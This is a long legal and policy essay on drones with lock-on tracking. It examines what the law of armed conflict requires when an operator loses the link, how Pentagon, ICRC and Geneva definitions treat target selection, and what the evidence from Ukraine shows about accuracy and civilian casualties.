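Suppose a drone is 1,000 metres from a military truck parked at the edge of a village when its operator locks on to the truck. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and arrives 36 seconds later. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second covers about 50 metres in that time, so anyone within 50 metres of the truck at lock-on could be standing beside it at impact. The table shows how this distance changes with the weapon.

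| Weapon and target | Time to impact | How far a person can walk |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin, target 2,000 metres away | 14 seconds | 20 metres |
| Drone, parked truck 500 metres away | 18 seconds | 25 metres |
| Drone, parked truck 1,000 metres away | 36 seconds | 50 metres |
| Drone, truck 1,000 metres away and driving off at 40 km/h | 60 seconds | 84 metres |
| Tomahawk cruise missile on a long flight | 100 minutes | 8.4 kilometres |

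A circle 50 metres in radius covers about 7,850 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. If the operator waits until the drone is 500 metres away, the radius halves and the area falls to a quarter. The blast reaches beyond the truck, which makes both circles larger.

The operator probably cannot see who is inside the circle, because a camera that shows an eight-metre truck as five pixels wide would show a person as about one pixel tall. The operator has to rely on another drone, troops nearby, or the location and time of day to know whether people are likely to be around.

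An attacker must weigh the civilian harm they can expect, and the law does not require certainty. An operator who locks on to a truck on a track near the front at three in the morning, with no sign of civilians, has little reason to expect anyone nearby. If a villager then walks up to the truck and dies, the decision was still lawful. If the truck is outside a shop at noon, the operator has to count the people who are likely to come past, even if the street is empty at lock-on. Their expected deaths may be excessive if the truck is empty but not if it is carrying missiles to a launcher. An attack that the operator should have expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if nobody comes past.

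A moving truck is harder to judge. If it drives away at 40 kilometres an hour, the drone closes the gap at only 60 kilometres an hour and needs a minute to catch up, while the truck travels another 670 metres. Because the operator has not chosen where the drone will explode, they have to consider where the road leads.

The target itself can also gain protection. The ICRC points out that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly hurt to fight. The rule against excessive harm covers only civilians, so it does not protect soldiers who surrender beside the truck. Article 41 does, if the attacker recognises or should recognise that they are surrendering. An operator cannot foresee every surrender, but an operator who has already seen the crew waving at the drone has good reason to expect one.

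The operator should also allow for tracker errors. Lawyers at the ICRC argue that judging whether a guided-bomb strike is lawful requires understanding how the bomb finds its target and how the enemy can interfere with it. By the same reasoning, a pilot should know that a tracker can switch from its target to a similar object. If a similar civilian truck is parked beside the military one, a strike on the civilian truck is a foreseeable result of the lock.

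### If the link is cut

Later events can make it unlawful to continue an attack, but they cannot make a lawful designation unlawful. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians has become excessive.

In the parked truck example, a family reaches the truck 20 seconds after lock-on, when the drone is about 440 metres away and has 16 seconds left to fly. Their deaths would clearly be excessive. The operator's obligations depend on what the operator knows and can still control.

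| State of the connection | What the operator knows | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Video and commands both work | Sees the family as the drone gets closer | Steer away |
| Video is lost, commands still get through | Nothing, unless another drone or a soldier reports the family | Steer away if a report arrives in time |
| Both are lost, another drone is watching | Sees the family on the other drone's video | Nothing, because no command can reach the drone |
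| Both are lost, nobody is watching | Nothing | Nothing |

In the last two rows, nobody breaches the duty to cancel, so the attack's legality depends only on the decision at designation, including whether the operator should have expected the family.

A pilot who knows that the drone will drop below the radio horizon, or that the target has a jammer, can foresee losing the link before impact and has to judge the attack at lock-on as if there will be no later check. A pilot who controls the drone through a cable may reasonably lock on in somewhat less certain conditions, because the pilot will probably still be connected if something changes.

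According to Sassòli and Quintin, bomber crews early in the Second World War and in Vietnam had orders to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify the target. But if a drone has locked on and has no link to its operator, the operator cannot call off the attack.

### Whether the duty to cancel requires a weapon that can be recalled

Negotiators in the 1970s disagreed over how much Article 57(2)(b) should require of attackers. Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive", and later declared that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware. Sassòli and Quintin adopt this reading. In their view, the duty to cancel applies only to an attacker who realises that the attack is unlawful, and carelessness falls under the separate duty to verify.

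Some states have also tried to limit who has to act. Switzerland at first accepted the article's duties only for commanders of battalions or larger units, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. Britain declared that the duty to cancel an attack "only extends to those who have the authority and practical possibility" to cancel it. Sassòli and Quintin accept the condition of practical possibility as obvious. They object to the condition of authority because a private who realises that he is about to kill civilians must stop, regardless of what the regulations say about his rank.

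Lock-on raises a harder problem, because the person who fires gives up in advance any practical possibility of cancelling the attack. One side in this dispute compares the drone to artillery. Nobody can recall a shell, and a howitzer shell fired at long range can be in the air for longer than 36 seconds, but lawyers do not call artillery unlawful for that reason. They judge the gunner by what he could foresee when he fired. Sassòli and Quintin's remarks on cruise missiles fit this view, since they suggest that the duty to cancel should take into account whether the missile's design allows the crew to abort or divert it. If it does not, the crew has no decision to which the duty could apply.

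The American position described earlier, that homing on a specific target barely changes the legal analysis, leads to the same result. So does Work's claim that once a person has started an attack, a weapon may complete it without further human oversight.

The other side replies that choosing a weapon is one of the precautions. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) applies before launch, when the attacker can still pick a weapon that can be stopped afterwards. If the duty did not cover this choice, an army could free its soldiers from the duty to cancel by buying weapons that nobody can recall.

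*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper published in October 2025 and reissued with an executive summary that December, holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it.

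Sassòli and Quintin reasoned similarly about cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. They thought coalition forces in the 2003 Iraq war had probably breached the duty to choose suitable weapons when they dropped cluster bombs in residential areas, because the coalition never explained why no other weapon would do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a one in ten chance that civilians will walk up to the truck after lock-on. A radio drone with lock-on loses its link in 60 percent of attacks, a fibre drone in 5 percent, and a pilot who still has a link stops nine out of ten attacks that should not go ahead. The radio drone would then hit civilians in about 6.4 attacks out of 100, and the fibre drone in about 1.5. If the chance of civilians walking up is only one in a thousand, the figures fall to about 6 and 1.5 in every 10,000 attacks, and the difference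 matters little compared with other reasons for choosing one drone over the other.

Some of those other reasons are legally relevant. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the factors that determine what is feasible include the safety of the attacker's own troops, the availability of alternatives and the need to save certain weapons for more important targets. A unit with two fibre drones left may keep them for a town and use lock-on over open fields. The cables can also lead the enemy back to the pilots. If the only real alternative is artillery, the duty to choose a suitable weapon may favour the lock-on drone, which is usually far more accurate than a shell.

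The artillery comparison holds for the duty to cancel an attack, which cannot require the impossible. It does not answer the argument about weapon choice, because the duty to choose a suitable weapon arises earlier and also applies to a gunner who has both a howitzer and a more suitable weapon available. The comparison also overlooks that a drone follows the truck, while a shell falls near the point the gunner aimed at, so the drone's operator cannot rely on having checked one area in advance.

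Precautions also include choosing how and when to attack. Sassòli and Quintin describe British pilots who attacked a bridge at Falluja, Iraq, in the 1991 Gulf War, after an earlier bomb had missed and hit a market. The pilots flew along the river so that a bomb that fell short or long would land in the water. For lock-on, comparable precautions include waiting until the truck has left the village and designating it from closer in, if the link allows.

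An army can deal with part of the problem before it fields the weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires member states to review new weapons and decide whether using them would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC adds that a change to a weapon's function requires a new review. On that view, an army that fits a lock-on module to an FPV drone should review the drone again, because it can now fly on without its pilot after the link fails.

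### The Red Cross on judgement in context

The ICRC's paper starts from the premise that states are abstractions and the law works only through the people who act for them. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must decide whether an attack is lawful in its particular circumstances, because the status of people and objects changes with time and place.

Surrender shows why the ICRC doubts that software can make this judgement. The law has no single agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC also distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, from those that become military through their use. A civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers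 is a lawful target only while carrying them.

The ICRC concludes from this that someone who activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, time and place.

The paper explicitly excludes weapons whose only automatic function is "locking on" to targets that someone has already defined. The ICRC indirectly explains that the difficulties it describes do not exist, or are smaller, when a person chooses to use force against a specific target at a specific time and place.

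A lock-on operator meets most of that condition. The operator knows the object, the time to within seconds and, if the target is parked, the place. To meet the ICRC's demand to foresee every possible strike, the operator only has to foresee what might happen to one object and its surroundings in 36 seconds. But the reasoning about context still applies to those seconds. Suppose a pilot marks a minibus carrying soldiers to the front. It stops, the soldiers get out, and the driver, a civilian, heads home. The tracker follows the minibus because it matches images and has no information about who is inside. The pilot's judgement was correct at lock-on but no longer correct at impact, and only somebody still watching could have corrected it.

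Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when a person activates it or only when it selects a target. The ICRC argues that the attack starts at activation, because people make their legal assessments then. Applied to lock-on, this would make everything from the handoff to impact part of a single attack, during which the ICRC expects attackers to keep gathering information as far as they can. An operator who turned to the next drone while the first was still sending video would then be neglecting a feasible precaution.

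### How states and scholars have replied

States agree with the ICRC about human judgement in general terms. In 2019 a group of government experts, meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, affirmed that human judgement was essential if autonomous weapons were to comply with the law. Seventy states made a similar statement at the United Nations in 2022. But the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what limits the existing rules impose, and gives this as a reason for a new treaty.

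The experts' draft report of July 2026 included parts of the ICRC's position. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required human judgement and control, included specific measures to put them into practice, and required testing in realistic conditions. But it contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed a provision limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the limit. Without the limit, an army could set an autonomous weapon to look for vehicles like the minibus, whose status as a target depends on who is using it that day.

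In November 2026 the members of the convention met in Geneva and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. An operator in Ukraine still has the same duties as those set in 1977.

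Some scholars dispute the ICRC's starting point, arguing that Article 57 does not require a human to make the judgements it describes, as long as the results comply. Sassòli and Quintin were more open to this in 2014 than the ICRC is now. They noted that a machine does not fear for its life and that people make mistakes more often than machines break down. But they also thought it would be very hard to encode in software the signs that persuade a person to call off an attack, and that armies would have to compare soldier and machine separately for each attack.

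That defence depends on a machine that assesses the target at least as well as a soldier would. Someone who relies on a simple tracker cannot use it, because the tracker does not assess the target at all. Once the link is gone, no person or program is checking for a white flag or a child beside the truck, so the operator's judgement at lock-on has to cover the whole flight.

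## Where the rules separate following a target from selecting one

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and a drone that keeps flying after losing its link tests what they mean by the term. Most of their definitions depend on the verb "select", so they cover a weapon that selects its own target but usually not one that follows a target a person has chosen. It is much less clear whether they cover a weapon that loses the chosen target and then follows another.

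### The Pentagon's two definitions

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and the current edition is from January 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) quotes both definitions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

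Under this wording, the Javelin and the lock-on drone are both semi-autonomous. The definition does not require a working link, so a drone stays in the same category when jamming cuts it off from its pilot. The category depends on who selected the object the drone is flying toward.

The two definitions overlap because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what it is intended to do. A missile intended only for targets a person has chosen, but able to attack others, fits both. According to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, many existing weapons meet several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their mode of operation. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, told the Future of Life Institute that nobody really knows what "select" means in the directive, and asked whether it meant "detect".

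Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify than the Javelin, because the crew can no longer hold fire when the seeker acquires the target. In a 2025 paper for the Geneva talks, quoted by Sari, the United States argued that the operator generally fires such a missile expecting it to find the target he intends to strike, and that there was good reason to exclude these weapons from the definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The argument is convincing when the intended tank is the only one in view as the seeker switches on. If three tanks are in view, the crew has chosen the place and time, but the seeker determines which tank the missile will hit.

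Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains that the label affects whether a manufacturer's system needs an extra formal review before development. The directive bans no weapon, although people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does. Gubrud objected to the 2012 edition because it did not require certification for semi-autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people.

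### A revision due in September

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). His memo gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended in September. News outlets do not appear to have reported a new edition by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

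The Pentagon may also have changed the policy without announcing it. In April it approved a revised, unpublished doctrine on how forces pick targets. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine says a person currently initiates each action, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

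The doctrine does not change the directive's definitions. If the Pentagon adopts such systems, though, how many of them need the extra review will depend on where the line between the two categories falls. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

### The Red Cross and the target profile

The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if, after a person activates it, it applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a "generalized target profile". The profile might be the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose or even know the specific target, and cannot tell exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The weapon need not use AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as a crude example.

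In the ICRC's view, locking on to a target that a person has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous. A Javelin's tracker, for example, works from a picture of one vehicle that a gunner has framed.

The ICRC and the Pentagon disagree about how to classify a weapon when a person chooses a group of targets. Work counts the bomb that releases 40 munitions as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles, and the directive allows for that. The ICRC lists "sensor-fused munitions", which detect and strike vehicles by themselves, among existing autonomous weapons, and Work's bomb appears to be of this type.

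The difference matters for lock-on when a pilot marks one truck in a convoy and the tracker switches to the next. Suppose the pilot's commander has ordered an attack on the whole convoy. Under the directive, a drone that hits the second truck has still struck a member of a group that a person selected. The commander's order is not enough under the ICRC's definition, because nobody chose that particular truck.

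### Sari's account of selecting

Sari writes that "to select" ordinarily means to choose between alternatives. Selecting requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer one. NATO armies spread this work over many steps. Staff look for objects of interest, study each one, check that it is a lawful target and put the approved ones on a list. Just before firing, troops confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. When a target turns up during the fighting, they go through similar steps faster and in less detail.

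Sari concludes that no weapon now does all of this by itself. Even with an autonomous weapon, people choose the kind of target and build the profile beforehand. He therefore thinks lawyers should look at which steps people carry out before activation and which they leave to the weapon.

Two weapons that home on radar signals show the difference. When a crew fires an anti-radiation missile such as the HARM at a particular air-defence radar, the missile uses that radar's emissions only to hit it more accurately, and Sari does not count this as target selection by the weapon. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area, searches for transmitting radars and attacks one if its signal matches a library of hostile signals. Sari calls that genuine target selection, because the operator chose only the kind of radar and the area.

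The HARMs that apparently switched to American radars in 1991 complicate this distinction. Sari's classification depends on what the crew chose at launch, so by that standard those missiles did not select a target.

He also argues that an attacker must verify the particular person or object under attack, not just its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objects does not help an attacker whose sensor has found a lorry. He cites an appeal ruling in the war-crimes case against Dragomir Milošević, in which the judges refused to accept that the character of the zone made attacks lawful and required a case-by-case decision.

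Sari concludes from this that nobody can finish verifying a target before activating an autonomous weapon, because verification isn't complete until someone or something has identified the actual object. The ICRC, by contrast, wants the user to assess every possible strike before activation.

### The wording in Geneva

The government experts in Geneva have changed their working definition several times. Sari traces the changes, and the right-hand column below shows what each version would have meant for a weapon that follows a target a person has chosen.

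| Date | Functions the weapon performs by itself | Effect on a lock-on weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement | Could count, because it carries out the attack by itself |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Could count as supporting them |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Could count if finding the target again is identifying it |
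| May 2025 | Select and engage | Probably outside, because a person selects |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | Disputed |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage, with an exemption | Outside if a person determined the specific target |

Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon could count as autonomous even if a person had set its target parameters. Some delegations warned in March 2026 that this could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armies already use lawfully. A sentence added to the chair's text on 5 March was meant to prevent this. In the June version, a system is exempt when the people who plan, order or execute the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged".

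Other delegations have the opposite worry, that if a weapon has to perform all three functions to count, an army could escape the definition by having a person nominally perform one of them, such as by approving every target the software proposes. A pilot who accepts a target box without looking closely might then be treated as having "determined" the target.

Sari thinks the worry is valid. He would return to the phrase "select and engage" and read "select" broadly enough to include identifying. Lawyers would then have to examine how much of the choosing the software did, and a pilot's click would not automatically settle the question.

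### Four cases

The table applies the wording of the three texts to four attacks. The entries are inferences from that wording and not official rulings.

| Case | Pentagon directive (2023) | Red Cross | Geneva draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin locked on before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Exempt |
| Drone locked on to a vehicle, then cut off from its pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Exempt |
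| The same drone after it has lost the vehicle and picked up a similar one | Semi-autonomous if its makers intended it to follow only the marked vehicle | Disputable, because nobody chose the second vehicle | Disputable, because a person determined a different target |
| Drone sent to an area to find a kind of object | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |

The first two rows are the same because the definitions concern the choice of target, and none requires a person to be able to stop the weapon afterward. People who want control until impact would object to both weapons because neither has a link through which a person could stop it.

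The Zaporizhzhia drone, which Ukrainian officials say carried a list of objects to attack, belongs in the last row. A defender of the weapon could reply that the petrol station was the specific target and the software only chose where on the site to strike. The American and Geneva wording depends heavily on how large a "target" can be, because if a whole petrol station can be one target, a defender could say the same of a depot or a village.

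### When the tracker settles on another truck

Suppose a pilot marks a military truck from 800 metres and loses the link a moment later. The truck drives behind a barn. A civilian truck of the same shape comes out on the far side, and the tracker follows it until the drone hits it. The drone's software, not a person, chose the civilian truck, so for the last few seconds the weapon seems to have selected and engaged a target by itself.

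Someone who thinks the drone is still semi-autonomous can answer that it malfunctioned. Its makers intended it to follow the marked truck, and the American definition depends on that intention. On this view, a Maverick that strayed from an Iraqi tank to a Marine vehicle would be a homing missile that failed. The Geneva exemption can be read the same way, since the pilot determined the target "to be engaged" before the failure. Reviewers also have to classify a weapon before anyone uses it, so they cannot base the classification on what each drone hits.

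This answer is persuasive when a tracker slips from one object to its neighbour without losing sight of either. It is weaker when engineers have programmed the tracker to search again for a lost target. A tracker that picks the best match among the candidates is working as designed, and its makers can expect it to pick the wrong one sometimes. If it finds lost objects no more reliably than the entrant in the 2026 video-tracking competition did, they can hardly claim that their weapon will engage only what the pilot marked.

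How the software searches matters more than whether the event is labelled a "malfunction". Some software keeps the picture of the marked truck and looks for that truck. In 2025 the chair of the Geneva experts described this as classifying an object "as the intended target", as distinct from matching whatever the weapon encounters to a general type. Other software discards the picture and runs a vehicle detector, much as the SCOUT prototype starts again with any drone after half a second. Any vehicle would then count as a target, which is how the ICRC describes a target profile. The pilot would have chosen only where the search begins, and the drone would belong in the last row of the table, with a smaller area to search.

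At long range, software that follows a chosen target is harder to tell apart from software that selects one. If the pilot marked a truck when it was five pixels long, the stored picture contains little more than a dark shape of a certain size. Almost any truck would match it, so the picture of one truck works much like a general description of trucks.

The length of the interruption also matters. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than six metres in half a second, which is less than its own length, so a vehicle the tracker finds within that distance is very probably the same one. After five seconds the truck could be anywhere within about 56 metres, an area a hundred times as large, with room for several other vehicles. Sari makes a similar point about missiles that lock on after launch. If the crew widens the search so that the seeker may take any target of a given class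 in an area, the missile becomes more like a weapon that selects its own target.

The drone's makers therefore have the best claim to the semi-autonomous label if the software searches only for the marked object, near its expected position, and stops after a short time. When the marine camera stops searching, its user can select the boat again. A drone without a link can't ask its pilot to do that, so it must crash or destroy itself, and the army loses some strikes that would have hit the right truck. If the makers keep those strikes by letting the software attack any similar vehicle, reviewers should treat the weapon as autonomous from the start, even though it will usually hit what the pilot marked.

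Nobody verified the civilian truck, whichever label applies. On Sari's account of verification, the pilot's check of the military truck does not cover another object. The pilot could still have acted lawfully if the swap was not foreseeable from what was known at lock-on.

### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, the government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Khaama Press reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

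The conference opened on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, once negotiators had spent hours arguing over a few words. Russian objections to the procedural rules had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to diplomats cited by the Greek outlet InfoCom. Procedural disputes also kept members from reviewing how well states are carrying out the existing convention, Nakamitsu said in Anews.

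The result was the two-year mandate described in the previous section. Nakamitsu said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. If the protocol keeps the exemption in the June draft, it would probably not restrict most of Ukraine's lock-on drones, because their pilots mark the target. It would affect drones like those Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine sent toward Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to attack whatever they found.

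Frustration with the consensus rule has revived the idea of negotiating elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, and after the conference the ICRC urged states to find a way to act on it. Some observers and former military officials say governments should prepare for a process outside the convention. A treaty made that way would not need Russian or American consent, but would bind only the countries that joined.

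## Whether lock-on has made strikes more accurate or spared civilians

The United States said at the Geneva talks in 2019 that using a reliable homing function could count as a precaution to protect civilians. But better homing protects civilians only if the pilot marked the right object, so a guidance module could raise both the hit rate and the number of civilians killed.

### What the makers claim

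The best-known figure for the hit rate comes from Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law. In September 2025 he told Litnarovych of the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media that the TFL-1 had made drone strikes two to four times as effective and added about 10 percent to the cost. An earlier article by Litnarovych cited a company release claiming a two- to fivefold rise for 10 to 20 percent more money.

When the module went into mass production that September, the news site Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. Nor had anyone published how often the module locks on to the wrong thing.

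No independent trial appears to have followed. In April, Smith (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that the makers of the UB60D, another drone with the module, also claimed a two- to fourfold gain. In July, DroneXL (2026) still relied on Azhnyuk's statements from the previous autumn.

The closest evidence to a front-line result is a report in the French newspaper Le Monde, relayed by RBC-Ukraine. One unit ordered the module despite early scepticism, and its first ten test launches all hit their designated targets. A soldier said the module could follow a moving target from 400 metres. The test results are encouraging, but a drone that hits only 74 percent of the time would also hit ten times in a row in about one series out of 20.

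### What pilots achieve by hand

A claim that a lock-on module multiplies hits depends on how often drones hit without it. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, gives the most carefully defined figure. A former Slovak officer, he kept his own statistics while serving for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit a correctly identified target and its charge exploded.

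Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. In about 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the charge failed to explode. Interference from other drones and jamming by the team's own side each caused about 3 percent to fail. If these categories do not overlap, about 10 percent failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries or pilots flying into trees.

Lock-on cannot prevent failures caused by duds. If it had saved every sortie that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming, and every sortie in the last 10 percent, the team's success rate would have risen to 84 percent, slightly less than double. The real gain would have been smaller, because jamming brings down some drones before their pilots have found a target. A team that already succeeds more than 25 percent of the time cannot quadruple its success rate.

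Jajcay's team also turned down requests when weather, technical faults or jamming ruled out a strike. When he counted those requests as failures, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent, which means the team declined between 43 and 115 requests for every 100 sorties it flew. A team with lock-on might accept some of the requests it now refuses because of jamming. Azhnyuk's higher figures are therefore more plausible as a gain in the share of requests that end in a hit than in the share of flights that do.

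CSIS estimates that 10 to 20 percent of hand-flown drones succeed, a much lower rate than Jajcay's. It described the rise to 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation as a three- to fourfold improvement, but that holds only if the hand-flown rate is near 20 percent. Across the full ranges, the improvement could be 3.5 to 8 times. CSIS also reported that one or two drones could now do the work of eight or nine. If each drone has the same chance of success, a team that needs eight or nine per target has a success rate of about 12 percent. At Jajcay's rate, it would need between two and three drones per target.

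Pilots' skill may explain much of this spread. Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is*, a blog post that reproduces an interview, reports success rates of about 70 to 80 percent for the best FPV pilots and 40 to 50 percent for moderately skilled ones. At those rates, the best pilots flying by hand would already match the success rate that CSIS's interviewees gave for automated drones.

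The way drone units are organised also affects their results. In February 2024, researchers from RUSI, a British think tank, saw the Ukrainian General Staff's records of how different formations had performed. Business Insider's *Armies need their own drone air force flown by specialist soldiers* (2024) reports their finding that the efficiency of drone operations rose from 10 percent to as much as 70 percent on some kinds of mission when a dedicated drone formation flew them. CSIS attributes an equally large improvement to automation. An army that gave new modules to its specialist units first would therefore record high hit rates with the modules even if they had no effect.

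Lock-on probably raises the hit rate, since it directly addresses the largest cause of failure in Jajcay's count. The gain likely ranges from almost nothing for an expert attacking an unprotected truck to a several-fold increase for a beginner attacking a vehicle with a jammer.

Lock-on can be worth buying even if the higher claims about it are false. Jajcay puts the cost of one sortie at about $500, which comes to about $1,160 per success at his team's success rate. If lock-on adds 10 percent to the cost of a sortie, it pays for itself once the success rate passes 47 percent. That may be why units have bought the modules without waiting for a trial.

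### What counts as a hit

These estimates also define success differently. Jajcay counted a success only if the charge exploded on the right target. CSIS's interviewees did not expect such precision, so they might count a drone that exploded two metres from a truck as a success.

Jajcay's targets were also unusually easy. Another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone, had already hit most of them before his team was sent to hit them again. Fewer than one sortie in ten was a precision strike that no other weapon could have made. A damaged vehicle has often stopped moving, and somebody has already identified it. His 43 percent may therefore overstate how often pilots steering by hand hit an undamaged, moving target.

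Ukraine's points scheme gives units another reason to count hits generously, and Defence Matters found that the rules for confirming a hit were not public. Units have much more reason to submit video of a burning tank than video of a drone turning toward the wrong vehicle. As publicly described, the scheme also awards no points to a pilot who recognises a civilian at the last moment and pulls away.

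### Operators who could see their victims

*Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, records that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and the end of April 2025. Its counts do not separate drones with lock-on from the rest. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of the casualties. The other 61 deaths and 282 injuries occurred in Russian-occupied territory.

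The monitors concluded that new technology had made the drones more precise but had "not increased civilian protection". Drones killed or injured civilians in at least 237 attacks on cars and buses, and attacked ambulances or rescue workers at least 29 times. In principle, an operator watching the target on live video should be able to take more care than a gunner firing a shell, as the Institute for the Study of War also argues.

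Some of these attacks may have been mistakes. The monitors saw footage of Ukrainian soldiers using unmarked cars, and found signs that Russian soldiers had used civilian cars and clothes. Men made up about two-thirds of the casualties from drones, compared with 50 to 55 percent from other weapons in the Kherson region. The monitors thought this might mean operators assumed men were soldiers, though men may also have spent more time on the open roads where drones attack. If the monitors are right, the operators made the error when they chose the target, and lock-on would not correct it.

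*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concludes that Russian drone operators around Kherson had a clear view of people who were visibly civilians and attacked them intentionally. Kherson is on the Dnipro River, with Russian forces on the opposite bank. The commission, which the UN Human Rights Council appointed, interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos and identified where 124 of them were filmed. The videos came from the drones' own cameras, so investigators could see what the operators had seen. In some cases the operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping an explosive. The commission found that Russian forces had committed war crimes and murder as a crime against humanity.

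A 68-year-old man told the UN monitors that he got out of his car near Kherson when he noticed a drone following it. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age, then raised his hands to show he was unarmed, but the operator dropped a shell on him. People who want human control until impact hope that an operator will notice such signals and stop. This operator could apparently see the man and could have held fire.

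By October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had found the same pattern of attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river. The commission (2025) reported that every type of short-range drone used in these attacks carried a live-streaming camera. According to local authorities, the attacks had killed more than 200 people and injured 2,000 since July 2024.

Most of the Kherson drones hovered over people, dropped explosives and flew home, while some crashed into their victims. A pilot whose drone is hovering has more time to look than one diving at a truck, and does not have to attack before the link fails. The pilots who hovered therefore had a better chance to judge what they were attacking than almost any FPV pilot, with or without lock-on.

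Telegram channels linked to the Russian units chose which videos to publish, so the videos cannot show how often other operators held fire. The commission could not reach a conclusion about Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians, because it had no access to the occupied areas, feared for the safety of witnesses and got no answers from Moscow. The UN monitors could not examine footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory because nobody had made it public.

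A later ceasefire suggests that civilian casualties depend heavily on whether operators are attacking at all. In October 2026 the monitors counted 6 civilians killed and 105 injured by all weapons in the Kherson region, fewer than in previous months. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) links part of the fall to a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from the city. While it lasted, the drones and cameras were presumably the same as before, but the monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the region, only from mines.

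Across the country, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 that month, about 15 percent of the total for the first 38 months of the war. Lock-on spread during the same period, but drones of every kind also became more common, and their range grew from about 10 kilometres to 30. The effect of lock-on therefore cannot be determined from the rise in casualties.

### More hits on right and wrong targets

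Human control until impact protects civilians only when the operator wants to protect them. If an operator is targeting civilians, lock-on makes the attacks more reliable. Jamming that stops a hand-flown drone protects a bus as well as a tank, and lock-on weakens that protection for both.

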